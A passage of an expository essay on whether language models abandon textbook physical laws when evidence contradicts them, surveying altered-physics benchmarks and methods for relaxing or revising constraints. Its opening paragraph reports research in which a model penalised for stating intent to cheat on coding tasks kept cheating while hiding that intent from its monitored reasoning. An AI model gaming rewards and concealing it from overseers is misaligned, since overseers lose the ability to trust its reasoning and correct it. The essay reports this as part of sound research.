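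In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. So penalising what a model states can change its statements without changing its behaviour. The experiment did not test whether this happens with a scientific law, and habits a language model learns from human text could produce the same silence without any penalty.

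To tell whether an answer is hidden or missing, researchers can look for it in the network's internal state, usually by fitting a small model, called a probe, to predict it from that state. Frame and colleagues cite work by Lees and others suggesting that free river networks develop internal quantities that track soil moisture and snow cover, though nobody trained them to predict either. Researchers can also retrain the network on a few correct examples and see whether its accuracy improves much faster than it would in a network that had never learned the answer.

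Both tests need some correct answers, and there are none for a superhuman model's most interesting claims. Researchers could get around this by using a law that experts already know to be false. For example, they could train a model with a penalty for predicting fivefold diffraction patterns, keep the quasicrystal data out of that stage, and then probe the model for what it learned about Shechtman's alloy in pretraining. If the probe found the fivefold pattern but the model answered that the alloy doesn't produce it, the penalty would have caused the third kind of loss.

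## Whether language models give up textbook laws when the evidence contradicts them

A language model can be biased towards a false law even without a penalty for breaking it. Its pretraining data contains huge numbers of textbooks and exam answers that state the accepted law as fact, and very little about alternatives. If the model's output agrees with a constraint based on that law, it may only be repeating the sources that the constraint's author relied on, so the agreement adds little support to the law.

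To test whether a model can give up a law it has learned, researchers need cases where the law is false and they know what is true instead. Past discoveries are of little use because the models have read about those too. Several groups have therefore programmed simulated worlds with altered physics. They usually let models take measurements in these worlds, and they compare the models' conclusions with the programmed laws.

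### Two arguments that models will stick to the textbook

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an agent trained to imitate human thought inherits its mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton say an agent that can't do this will only repeat what people already know.

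They also object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action rather than its measured consequences. An agent trained on such rewards can't learn a strategy that the person underrates. Label-free training under a domain law has the same weakness, since the law is an opinion people formed before the model produced anything.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a different complaint in his essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025). He wrote that current training produces models like excellent students, who can give answers that somebody already has but are too compliant to do more. He argued that breakthroughs come from people who ask a question nobody else asked or doubt something everybody believes. His example is special relativity, which starts by assuming, against the common sense of its time, that light has the same speed for every observer. He wanted tests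 of whether a model can challenge what it learned in training and follow up small hints.

If Silver and Sutton are right, models should improve a great deal once they can run experiments, but if Wolf is right, a model may do well when asked to find a new law and still never look for one unprompted.

### Finding an altered law on request

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws from 12 areas of physics. In one task, for example, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, describes 27 tasks in each area, or 324 in total. The 27 tasks combine three versions of the law, three levels of difficulty and three settings, which range from the bare equation to a complex system that also contains other, known equations. The model chooses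 inputs, sees the outputs and submits a formula, which counts as correct if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, whatever its constants.

GPT-5 did best, with 75.9%, according to Paper Notes' summary of *NewtonBench*. Every task had an altered law, so a model that kept to the textbook version would have scored close to zero. On complex systems, GPT-5's score fell to 40.3%. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, put the figure for frontier models on complex tasks at roughly 30% and add that slight measurement noise about halved performance. These failures look more like trouble untangling equations than failure to give up the textbook law. Giving the stronger models a code interpreter made them worse, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the models settling on a formula before they had explored enough.

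Most of NewtonBench's alterations change a formula but not which variables matter. To test whether a model could work out the relevant variables itself, Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds with features such as invisible particles, an extra dimension, or a force that changes over time. The model places test particles, watches where they go, and submits a short explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It passes only if the program's error is below 10% of the natural spread of the trajectories and another language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a human-written rubric.

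Eleven models tried each of the 22 worlds five times. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about a quarter of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 22% and 36%. Four of the other nine models never passed a world. All the worlds have altered physics, so there is no score on ordinary physics to compare with these.

GPT-5.5 predicted trajectories more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but explained the worlds less well overall. Its predictions kept improving after four rounds of experiments, but its explanations and pass rate did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it picks one kind of law early and then adjusts the parameters. Both models did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as a third kind of particle. In one failure, the model measured at too few moments to detect that the force varied with time. A model can therefore give up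 the textbook formula and still consider only the possibilities a textbook would list.

### Separating recall from inference

A model's correct answer about ordinary physics may come from memory or from the data, and the score alone doesn't show which. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving models the same problems with and without evidence. It uses 20 classical laws, such as Ohm's law and Kepler's law of orbital periods, and 24 relations from journal papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. Each law has a real and an altered version with the same inputs and outputs. For instance, a real pendulum's period depends on its length and not on the mass of the bob. The alterations to that law include making the period depend on the mass and adding a term that combines mass and length.

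Nine models worked under three conditions. They saw no measurements in the first, got four chosen by the researchers in the second, and chose their own experiments one at a time in the third. For the classical laws, the table shows how often all of a model's predictions for unseen inputs were within tolerance when it had to find the formula without a list of candidates.

| Model | Real law: no data | Real: four measurements | Real: own experiments | Altered law: no data | Altered: four measurements | Altered: own experiments |
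|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 18% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0% | 15% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52% | 87% | 48% | 0% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 52% | 78% | 37% | 0% | 10% | 3% |

Without any measurements, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, got 57% of the real laws right from recall alone. Recall could not help with the altered laws, so every success there came from the evidence. Given four measurements, Astra always fit laws whose form it already knew, but it found only a fifth of the altered laws. That rose to 95% when it chose its own experiments.

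That jump supports Silver and Sutton's remedy. It is harder to reconcile with a strong version of their diagnosis, because Astra learned most of its physics from human text and still dropped the inherited formulas when the measurements disagreed. They could reply that models like Astra have also had a lot of reinforcement learning, and that a few dozen measurements in one session are very different from the continuous experience they have in mind. The weaker models did not benefit from being free to experiment. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse with its own experiments than with the four it was given, even on real laws.

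Zhao and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which the submitted formula must match the true one exactly. Astra met it in 63% of runs on the real classical laws and 1.7% on the altered ones. They suggest that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting an altered relation, but a model whose predictions are within tolerance 95% of the time has clearly accepted that the textbook is wrong about this world. They also report that powerful models tend to fit the data with polynomials instead of looking for a formula with a physical meaning. The exact-match standard is also harsh. In a separate test, when Astra was given both candidate formulas and asked which one held, its predictions in the altered worlds were within tolerance every time, but only 85% of its answers counted as exact.

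The recent laws also test how much familiarity matters, because Astra's training data reportedly stop at 30 April 2026, before any of the papers appeared. Running its own experiments, Astra found the exact formula for 19.4% of the real recent laws and 16.7% of the altered ones. So the large gap on the classical laws nearly disappears when the model can't have known the real version. But the researchers altered the two collections differently, so harder alterations may also explain part of the classical gap.

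An overseer would find a polynomial answer hard to use. The polynomial contradicts the law and predicts well, but it doesn't show which premise of the law has failed, so nobody can tell where else the law might fail.

### Keeping the familiar part of a law

An altered law is often the old law plus something new. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with real data and at least one published formula. In the first half of their test, 14 models try to fit the real data better than the published formulas do. In the second half, the researchers add or change a term in a published formula, for example by making earthquake shaking fade faster with distance. They hide the altered formula in a simulator and add noise modelled on the scatter in the real data. The model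 chooses what to measure in the simulator.

GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems, and GPT-4o-mini recovered it in none. The most common failure was finding the published part of the law but missing the addition. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades in an absorbing liquid, all 14 models recovered the published form but none found the full altered law.

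The researchers also tested which formulas each model already knew. They gave it only a description of the inputs and outputs, asked for the formula five times, and counted three matches as recall. Every model recalled the same 11 published formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. The models recovered the published form in the simulator 92% of the time when all of them knew the formula, compared with 61% when none did. But the rate of full recovery was 12% to 13% in both groups. Knowing the old law helped a model find the old part again, but seems to have had no effect on whether it found the new part.

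On the real data, the average model beat the best published formula on 36% of the problems whose formulas no model knew, and on 12% of those whose formulas every model knew. Models may defer to famous formulas, or famous formulas may be good enough to leave little room for improvement, and the data can't show which. GPT-6 averaged 51.3 on a scale where 50 means matching the best published formula. It scored 72.5 in the altered worlds, but that scale measures recovery of a formula's structure, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Some departures from accepted theory were errors. On a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

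Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, examined where in a chain of reasoning models revert to textbook laws. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of a world, stated its rules, rewrote the rules so that someone else could apply them, made predictions, and reviewed their own work. The models ran no experiments. Each made five attempts at each of three worlds, for 45 attempts in all.

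1. In the first world, force is proportional to velocity ($F = mv$) instead of acceleration ($F = ma$). A steadily pulled block moves at full speed at once and stops when the pull ends. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts.
2. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and a cart stops because nobody is pushing it. Models have read about this theory many times, nearly always with the comment that it is wrong. They again passed 6 of 15.
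3. In the third, called Decay World, every quantity that someone can measure directly loses 1% of its value per second. The models passed none of 15.

In the first world, the textbook law caused four of the nine failures. Gemini went back to $F = ma$ in four of its five attempts, although the descriptions contradicted it. GPT-5.5 had the right rules every time but failed three attempts because its list of them was bloated or disorganised, and Claude failed two because it garbled a rule when rewriting it. In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong, because they used a relation from ordinary physics. In an invented example, if a pendulum's length shrinks by 1%, ordinary physics shortens its period by about 0.5%, but Decay World's rule would shorten it by 1%.

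The models' checks of their own work didn't help much. In the first world, six attempts contained an error in the rules or the rewriting, and the model's review reported no earlier error in five of them. A supervisor therefore can't count on a model to notice when it has slipped back into standard physics.

### Exploring without being given a question

All of these tests give the model a task, and some include a warning that the laws may be different. A model that rejects a textbook law after such a warning is following the prompt's suggestion, so the result is little evidence for or against Wolf's complaint. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed both the task and the warning. Their system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that it can push, throw and carry, and lets it build instruments.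 The instruction is to explore freely and report what it learns. Fourteen rooms each have one altered law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. In one altered room, a hidden force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time.

A report counts as a discovery if it states the altered law correctly and the model's own experiments support it. Another language model judges both criteria. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Astra's experiments supported 97.6% of its reports, but only 19% of the reports identified the whole law. Astra often found only part of it, for example that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence.

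Some models saw the anomaly and ignored it. When the red ball began to move by itself, Astra postponed its planned test and measured how long the ball took to restart. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but went on with its plan. Physicists ignored Cox's asymmetry in much the same way in 1928.

Yang and colleagues then told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way. Taking away its ability to build instruments cut the rate to 4.8%.

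These results are the best support for Wolf so far. Most current models didn't turn a strange observation into a confirmed law without being asked, and a hint improved the best model's results. But the hint also included a clue, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of unwillingness to doubt. Even when given the task and the clue, Astra failed more than 70% of the time, so much of the difficulty is in working out the law rather than in being willing to look for it.

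The room with ordinary physics tests for the opposite fault, reporting anomalies that don't exist. The judge rejected 36% of the reports about this room because they claimed a false anomaly or gave an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek Flash, for example, decided that a grey floor tile had low friction after comparing pushes on a ball that was already moving. The judge rejected none of Astra's reports. A model that finds new physics everywhere would be useless for identifying real violations, so this control matters as much as the discovery rate.

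### What a simulated world cannot show

The designers of an altered world know its law and can normally write it as a short formula. Nobody had written down the true law of gravity before Einstein, and finding it took new ideas about space and time as well as a different exponent. Models already struggle with small steps towards realism. LongChang's scene designer, itself a language model, built three harder rooms using laws from two rooms that Astra had solved at least some of the time, and Astra solved none of the three.

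The altered laws also differ greatly from the textbook ones. If gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5, doubling the distance leaves the force 41% stronger than Newton's law predicts, and almost any experiment will reveal the difference. The exponent of 2.00000016 that Hall proposed to explain Mercury's orbit would have changed the same force by about one part in nine million. A model that drops Newton's law in the first case may well keep it in the second, where nearly all the evidence still agrees with it.

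A model may also guess that it is in a test. SciGame's instructions mention that the world may differ from familiar laws, and DiscoverPhysics opens with a similar warning. Zhang's prompts forbid words such as "acceleration" and "Newton", which is also a hint. The SciGame results contain some evidence of such guessing. When GPT-5.5 had to choose between a classical law and its altered version without any data, its predictions matched the altered world in 32% of the runs where that world was the true one. Outside a simulator, a model that distrusted Ohm's law a third of the time without evidence would be wrong in nearly all of those cases.

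Most importantly, the simulators have no faulty instruments. SciGame returns the true value, rounded to the instrument's resolution. DiscoverPhysics and SciLaws-Bench add random scatter, which a model can average out. So if a careful series of measurements disagrees with the textbook, the textbook must be wrong, and Duhem's problem of choosing which assumption to give up hardly arises. The OPERA team had a result that contradicted special relativity, and they needed to be suspicious enough of it to measure the fibre again. To test for that suspicion, somebody would have to build a simulator in which sometimes the law is false and sometimes an instrument is faulty, and score the model on telling which.

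## Constraints that can be relaxed or revised

When observations conflict with a law, somebody has to decide whether to tolerate the exception, correct the law, drop it, or conclude that the observations are wrong. Computer scientists and statisticians have developed a method for each choice. All four methods compare laws with observations, so none can revise a law from a model's outputs alone.

### Weighted rules

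If every rule in a set is hard, a state of the world that breaks even one of them has zero probability. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, softened this by giving each rule $i$ a weight $w_i$. The probability of a state $x$ is then

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big),$$

where $n_i(x)$ counts the cases in which $x$ obeys rule $i$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all states add up to one. Other things being equal, each extra violation of a rule divides the probability by $e^{w_i}$. A weight of 0.7 halves it, a weight of 2.3 divides it by ten, and an infinite weight turns the rule back into a hard constraint.

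Their example includes the rules that smoking causes cancer (weight 1.5) and that friendless people smoke (weight 2.3). Neither is true of everyone, but both help predict who smokes or gets cancer. Weights also keep a set of rules usable when some of them conflict. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting hard rules make the whole set useless. If the rules are weighted, the conflict only makes some states less likely than others.

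This gives a rough way to handle Duhem's problem. Suppose a model's prediction for the sealed vessel is correct but fails the weighing check. Then at least one of three statements is false: that the program counts every product, that the balance read correctly, and that chemical reactions conserve mass. If an expert gives these statements the weights 3, 5 and 14, there is an 88% chance that only the program is at fault, a 12% chance that only the balance is, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance that only the law is. These weights are invented, and the probabilities are only as reliable as the weights.

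A computer can also learn weights from recorded cases. For a single rule whose cases are independent, the best-fitting weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of cases that obey the rule to cases that break it. If 990 of 1,000 cases obey it, the weight is ln 99, or about 4.6. If all 1,000 obey it, the best-fitting weight is infinite, so the rule becomes a hard constraint merely because nobody has recorded an exception. Adding one imaginary case that obeys the rule and one that breaks it lowers the weight to about 6.9, but somebody has to decide how many imaginary cases to add.

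The formula also penalizes every violation separately. With a weight of 4.6, ten violations make a state about $10^{20}$ times less probable. This is reasonable if the violations are isolated accidents, but not if the law is false under some condition, because then all ten have the same cause. The remedy is to add a statement such as "parity holds for the weak force", with its own weight, and apply the rule to weak decays only if that statement is true. Ten violations then lower the log-probability by little more than the weight of that one statement. This works only if somebody has thought of the condition, as Lee and Yang did in 1956.

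### A law plus the smallest correction

A weight says how surprising an exception is but doesn't describe it. To predict what happens where a law fails, the law needs a correction. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, developed a method called APHYNITY for systems that change over time. If $X$ is the state of the system and $F$ is the true rule for how it changes, they write

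$$\frac{dX}{dt} = F(X) = F_p(X) + F_a(X).$$

Here $F_p$ is the known law, with constants to be estimated, and $F_a$ is a neural network that models whatever the law leaves out. A flexible network could learn everything by itself, so that the law contributes nothing. The method therefore selects, among all the pairs that reproduce the observations, the one with the smallest $F_a$, measured roughly by the square root of the sum of its squared values on the data.

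Training goes as follows:

1. Start from the first state in an observed series and simulate forward with the current law and network.
2. Measure the gap between the simulated series and the observed one.
3. Adjust the law's constants and the network to reduce the size of $F_a$ plus $\lambda$ times the gap.
4. Increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the gap that remains, and repeat.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems whose true equations they knew. They gave it a law with a piece missing and compared the constants it found with those from fitting the incomplete law alone.

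| System | Missing from the law | Error in constants, law alone | Error in constants, with correction | Squared size of correction | Same, with the full law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | friction | 13.2% | 4.0% | 132 | 8.5 |
| Wave | damping | 10.4% | 0.31% | 71 | 4.5 |
| Reacting, diffusing chemicals | the reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% | 67 | 0.0000015 |

In all three systems, the corrected law also forecast better than either the incomplete law or a neural network with no law. The last column shows that the correction shrank when the law was already complete, so its size indicates how much a law leaves out. When the researchers trained a law and a network together without requiring the correction to be small, the error in the chemical constants was 6.4% instead of 2.3%.

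They also proved that the smallest correction is unique when every possible $F$ has exactly one nearest law in the family of allowed laws. This condition would fail if, for instance, the allowed laws formed a circle and the truth lay at its centre. When it holds, the method picks the law nearest to the truth.

The nearest law can still have the wrong constants. The pendulum's acceleration is $-\omega_0^2 \sin\theta - \alpha v$, where $\theta$ is the angle, $v$ the speed at which it changes and $\alpha$ the friction. Minimising the squared correction for a frictionless law gives

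$$\omega^2 = \omega_0^2 + \alpha\,\frac{\overline{v\sin\theta}}{\overline{\sin^2\theta}},$$

where the bars are averages over the data. A pendulum passes each angle in both directions, so $v\sin\theta$ averages out to nearly zero over whole swings and $\omega$ comes out nearly right. If the missing effect grows along with the law's own term, nothing cancels, and the estimated constant is wrong.

Approximately symmetric networks apply the same idea to symmetries. Any prediction can be split into a symmetric part, which is its average over all the transformed versions of the input, and a remainder. In the invented example of Wu's cobalt, with relative rates of 1.2 and 0.8, the symmetric part is 1.0 and the remainder is plus or minus 0.2. In 2021 Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed building each layer of a network as the sum of a symmetric layer and an unrestricted one, with training that favors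 the symmetric layer. Such a network can learn the 0.2 if it has enough data on beta decay. With little data it will predict a remainder closer to zero, for the same reason that a penalty shrank the estimate of the drug's effect.

### Switching axioms on and off

Sometimes the right response is to drop a law. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) describes AI-Hilbert, a program that searches for a formula while choosing which of its starting assumptions, or axioms, to use.

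The program writes each axiom as a polynomial that equals zero, such as $h_1 = 0$. A formula $q = 0$ follows from the axioms if $q$ is a sum of them, each multiplied by some polynomial:

$$q = \beta_1 h_1 + \beta_2 h_2 + \dots$$

For example, adding $a - b = 0$ and $b - c = 0$ gives $a - c = 0$. (Inequalities need extra terms.) The distance $d(q)$ measures how far $q$ is from the nearest formula that follows from the axioms, and is zero if $q$ itself follows. Given data points $x_1, \dots, x_m$, AI-Hilbert looks for the $q$ that minimises

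$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} |q(x_i)| + \lambda\, d(q).$$

The first term is the misfit to the data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the theory counts against it.

This scheme fails when the axioms contradict each other. If they include $x - 1 = 0$ and $x - 2 = 0$, subtracting the second from the first gives $1 = 0$, and multiplying by any polynomial $p$ gives $p = 0$. Every formula then follows from the theory, so $d(q)$ is always zero. To prevent this, Cory-Wright and colleagues give each axiom an on-off variable. An axiom that is off must have a multiplier of zero, and only a limited number can be on. The program then searches for the subset of axioms that gives a formula that fits the data well.

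Their first test of this used a clock that works by bouncing light between two mirrors. Five axioms led to Einstein's result that a moving clock runs slow. A sixth, false one treated light like a ball thrown from a moving vehicle, so that the vehicle's speed adds to its own. If it replaces the relativistic axiom about the moving clock, the clock doesn't slow at all. The program could use at most five axioms. With real measurements of how a clock's rate depends on its speed, it recovered

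$$\frac{f}{f_0} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}},$$

where $f$ is the moving clock's frequency, $f_0$ the stationary clock's, $v$ the speed and $c$ the speed of light. But the researchers had told the program that it must exclude either the false axiom or the relativistic one it conflicted with. The data only had to settle a choice between two named suspects, which is much easier than finding one false law in a long list.

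The second test was closer to a real revision. The researchers gave the program five correct axioms about gravity and orbits, plus a formula that an earlier program had fitted to data on planets around other stars:

$$p^2 m_1 = 0.1319\,(d_1 + d_2)^3.$$

Here $p$ is the orbital period, $m_1$ the star's mass, and $d_1 + d_2$ the distance between the two bodies. The formula leaves out the planet's mass, $m_2$. This makes the predicted period about 0.05% too long for a planet with a thousandth of the star's mass, and 41% too long for two stars of equal mass. Using four real observations of binary stars and at most five axioms, the program discarded the formula and derived Kepler's third law with both masses in it. A few data points were enough because they came from conditions where the formula fails badly, and data on thousands more planets would have helped much less.

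Axioms can also reduce the amount of data required. In an experiment with noise-free simulated orbits, the program needed 71 data points to find Kepler's law with no axioms, and 46 with every axiom except the one about the centre of mass.

The method requires a person to supply the axioms as polynomials, which rules out many laws that involve derivatives or integrals, and to choose $\lambda$ and the budget. An axiom is on or off for the whole problem, so the program can't keep the planetary formula for planets and drop it for binary stars. If the measurements are bad, it may also discard a true axiom because a false one fits better. Listing the axioms is itself a problem in some fields. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, since quantum mechanics and gravity, for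 example, are not consistent with each other.

### Changing the rule or changing the data

People who maintain databases face the same choice about what to give up. Their rules are often functional dependencies, which state that rows with the same values in certain columns must also have the same value in another. *On the Relative Trust between Inconsistent Data and Inaccurate Constraints* (Beskales, Ilyas and colleagues, 2012) uses a made-up table of ten employees in which six rows break the rule that people with the same name have the same income.

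| Row | Name | Birth date | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Danielle Blake | 9 Dec 1970 | 120k |
| 5 | Danielle Blake | 9 Dec 1970 | 100k |
| 6 | Hong Li | 27 Oct 1972 | 90k |
| 9 | Hong Li | 8 Mar 1979 | 84k |
| 8 | Ning Wu | 3 Nov 1982 | 90k |
| 10 | Ning Wu | 8 Nov 1982 | 95k |

The rule may be wrong, because two people can share a name. The data may also be wrong, because the company collected them from several sources and could have entered someone twice. Beskales and colleagues express relative trust as $\tau$, the largest number of table cells that a repair may change. A small $\tau$ means the user trusts the data more than the rule. For each $\tau$, their method looks for the smallest change to the rule after which changing at most $\tau$ cells can fix the remaining conflicts. It changes a rule only by adding conditions, which weakens it.

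| Changes allowed ($\tau$) | Rule after repair | Incomes changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same name means same income | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | Same name and birth date means same income | 1 (Danielle Blake's) |
| 0 | Same name, birth date and phone number means same income | 0 |

The method leaves the choice among these repairs to someone who knows the company, because the table doesn't contain enough information to decide. Ning Wu's two birth dates are five days apart, so the rows could describe two people, or one person whose date somebody mistyped. The middle repair treats the rows as two people without any evidence for that.

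The last repair shows what can go wrong when people trust the data completely. No two rows in the table have the same phone number, so no pair can break the new rule, which makes it useless as a check. To discourage such repairs, Beskales and colleagues allow a larger penalty for using columns that nearly identify a row than for using others.

Adding a column to a rule is much like adding a premise to a law. The law "No solid has fivefold symmetry" was true again, and still useful, after crystallographers added "if it is periodic". Adding "if it is not an aluminium–manganese alloy" would also have removed the conflict with Shechtman's sample, but the law would then have failed for the next quasicrystal, and it could no longer have been used to catch ordinary errors about this alloy.

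### When the correction absorbs an error

A correction that makes a law fit the data may describe a real effect, a bad instrument or an error elsewhere in the calculation. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed how hard these are to tell apart with a very simple machine. Ideally, the work it does is $y = \beta x$, where $x$ is the effort put in and $\beta$ is its efficiency, which is truly 0.65. Friction reduces the actual work to

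$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) reports fits of the ideal law alone to noisy data with efforts from 0.1 to 4. With 11 observations, the estimate of the efficiency $\beta$ was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The extra data reduced the uncertainty around a wrong value, so the true efficiency went from three standard deviations away from the estimate to more than six.

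The obvious remedy is to add an unknown correction $\delta(x)$, which the researchers modelled as a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical description of a smooth curve. The estimate of $\beta$ then became much less certain but still missed the true value, and more data didn't help. The reason is simple. If $r(x)$ is what the machine really does, then for any value of $\beta$ the correction

$$\delta(x) = r(x) - \beta x$$

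fits perfectly. The data determine the sum of the law and the correction, but they don't determine how to divide it. Lecture slides titled *Uncertainty quantification* introduce the flexible correction under the heading "An appealing, but flawed, idea".

Requiring the smallest correction gives a unique division between the law and the correction, but not the right one. With unlimited, evenly spread data between 0.1 and 4, the straight line nearest to the machine's true curve has a slope of 0.565, so the smallest-correction method would give that efficiency too. Its correction would be positive at low effort and negative at high effort. A physicist who took the correction literally would conclude that something makes the machine outperform its ideal efficiency at low effort, even though the law is missing only friction.

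Bad data can produce the same kind of false discovery. A program that corrects special relativity as little as possible would have fit the data from OPERA's faulty cable by letting neutrinos travel slightly faster than light. The river model with an extra channel for unrecorded water leaves a similar doubt, because the water it adds in the western states might come from underground or from snow that the gauges missed.

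### Replies to the objection

One reply is to check the correction against data from a different instrument. A real effect should have the same size in both data sets, whereas an effect caused by a fault in one instrument should appear in only one. The second set helps only to the extent that its likely errors differ from those of the first, which is why ICARUS could expose OPERA's error and OPERA's own repeat run could not.

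Another reply is to limit the correction using what people know about its likely cause. In the machine, friction has no effect at zero effort and takes away more as effort increases. O'Hagan built this in by requiring the correction and its slope to be zero at $x = 0$, and the slope to be negative at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. With realistic limits of this kind, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency. But setting such limits requires real knowledge of what the law leaves out. If a law has failed for a reason nobody has thought of, a limit based on friction could exclude that reason. Requiring a correction to exceed all known measurement errors before anyone blames the law has a similar weakness, because an unknown error, such as OPERA's cable fault, can be far larger.

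A correction is less likely to pass a test by accident if the test lies outside the range of the fitted data. In O'Hagan's example, more data improved predictions at an effort of 1.5 but not at 6, because every observation lay below 4. At an effort of 6, a fit of the ideal law alone would predict about 3.4 units of work, but the machine does 3.0. Hall's altered exponent for gravity, fitted to Mercury, failed when applied to the Moon. The formula that AI-Hilbert discarded also fitted planets well but failed on binary stars.

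A correction that fails outside the range should not become a constraint for the wider range, but its failure doesn't show that the original law was right. The correction may still describe a narrow set of conditions well, or a different correction may be needed.

### Why a model's outputs can't take the place of observations

All of these methods depend on observations. Rule weights can't be learned without recorded cases, though an expert can still choose them. If there is no observed series to reproduce, the smallest correction to a law is zero, so the law stays unchanged. Without data, AI-Hilbert can still derive consequences from consistent axioms, but it has no basis for choosing between contradictory ones.

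A law revised to fit a superhuman model's answers can no longer detect the errors in those answers, even though the answers are plentiful and may be more accurate than any human theory. Suppose the model's answer to question $x$ is $f(x)$, and the law predicts $L(x)$. Treating the answers as data gives the correction $f(x) - L(x)$, which fits perfectly whether the model is right or wrong. The revised law then describes the model, so the model will satisfy it.

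The same thing can happen less obviously when a simulated data set comes from the model under test, or when a program has used the model to fill in missing measurements or remove outliers. The repair of the employee table has the same problem if the model supplied the incomes. Whoever revises a law therefore needs to know where each number came from, which is one reason to keep that information in the law's record.

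### A procedure for revising a constraint

A revision procedure has to specify who may change a constraint and what evidence they need. Anyone, including the model's developers, should be able to open a dispute. While the dispute is open, the existing constraint stays in force, and the disputed output stays on file with the versions of the model, data and constraint that produced the violation. Sending a case to reviewers does not in itself change the law, since they may accept one answer as an exception and leave the constraint unchanged.

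The people who train a model shouldn't decide whether to relax a constraint, because loosening it improves their model's results. An expert who has built a career on the law may be biased toward keeping it, so larger changes need more people involved in the decision and stronger evidence.

| Change | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the program | A programmer and an expert on the law | A known true case that the old program rejects, and known false cases that the new one still rejects |
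| Change the tolerance | An expert on the law and one on the instruments | Repeated measurements, or reference models like those in HydroTuring |
| Add a premise or narrow the scope | Several experts, some from outside the project | Measurements by separate groups, or a proof or counterexample that people have checked |
| Withdraw or replace the law | A recognised body of experts in the field | Independent replication, and a replacement that also explains the old law's successes |

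The last two rows are strict because a single result is poor support for a large change. Cornelio and colleagues argue that major findings need evidence from several directions, including careful checks of the data, independent replication and agreement with theory. Their example is the astronomer Walter Adams, who announced in 1924 that he had confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens light. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed, and critics used the episode against Einstein for decades.

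The smallest revision that deals with the evidence is usually the best one, as long as the constraint can still fail. When parity broke down in weak decays, physicists had no reason to stop using it for electromagnetism. A record of that constraint, kept in versions, might have looked like this:

| Version | Statement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before 1956 | The mirror image of any process is equally likely | None; first version |
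| 2, 1956 | The same, but marked as untested for the weak force | Lee and Yang's review found no experiment that had tested it there |
| 3, 1957 | The mirror image of any electromagnetic or strong process is equally likely | Wu's cobalt experiment, and muon decays at Columbia |

Version 2 doesn't change the verdict on any measurement, but a reviewer can see from it how little a violation in weak decays would count against an answer. Each entry should also name the people who approved it and cite the evidence.

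Old versions of a law have to stay available. Because the 2020 and 2025 predictions of the muon's magnetism both remain in print, anyone can check how much of the present agreement with experiment came from the change. After a revision, somebody should recheck the stored violations against the new version, because some rejected answers may now pass. The revision doesn't repair models already trained under the old version. Their developers need to know which version each model trained on, so they can retrain it or at least distrust its answers where the law has changed.

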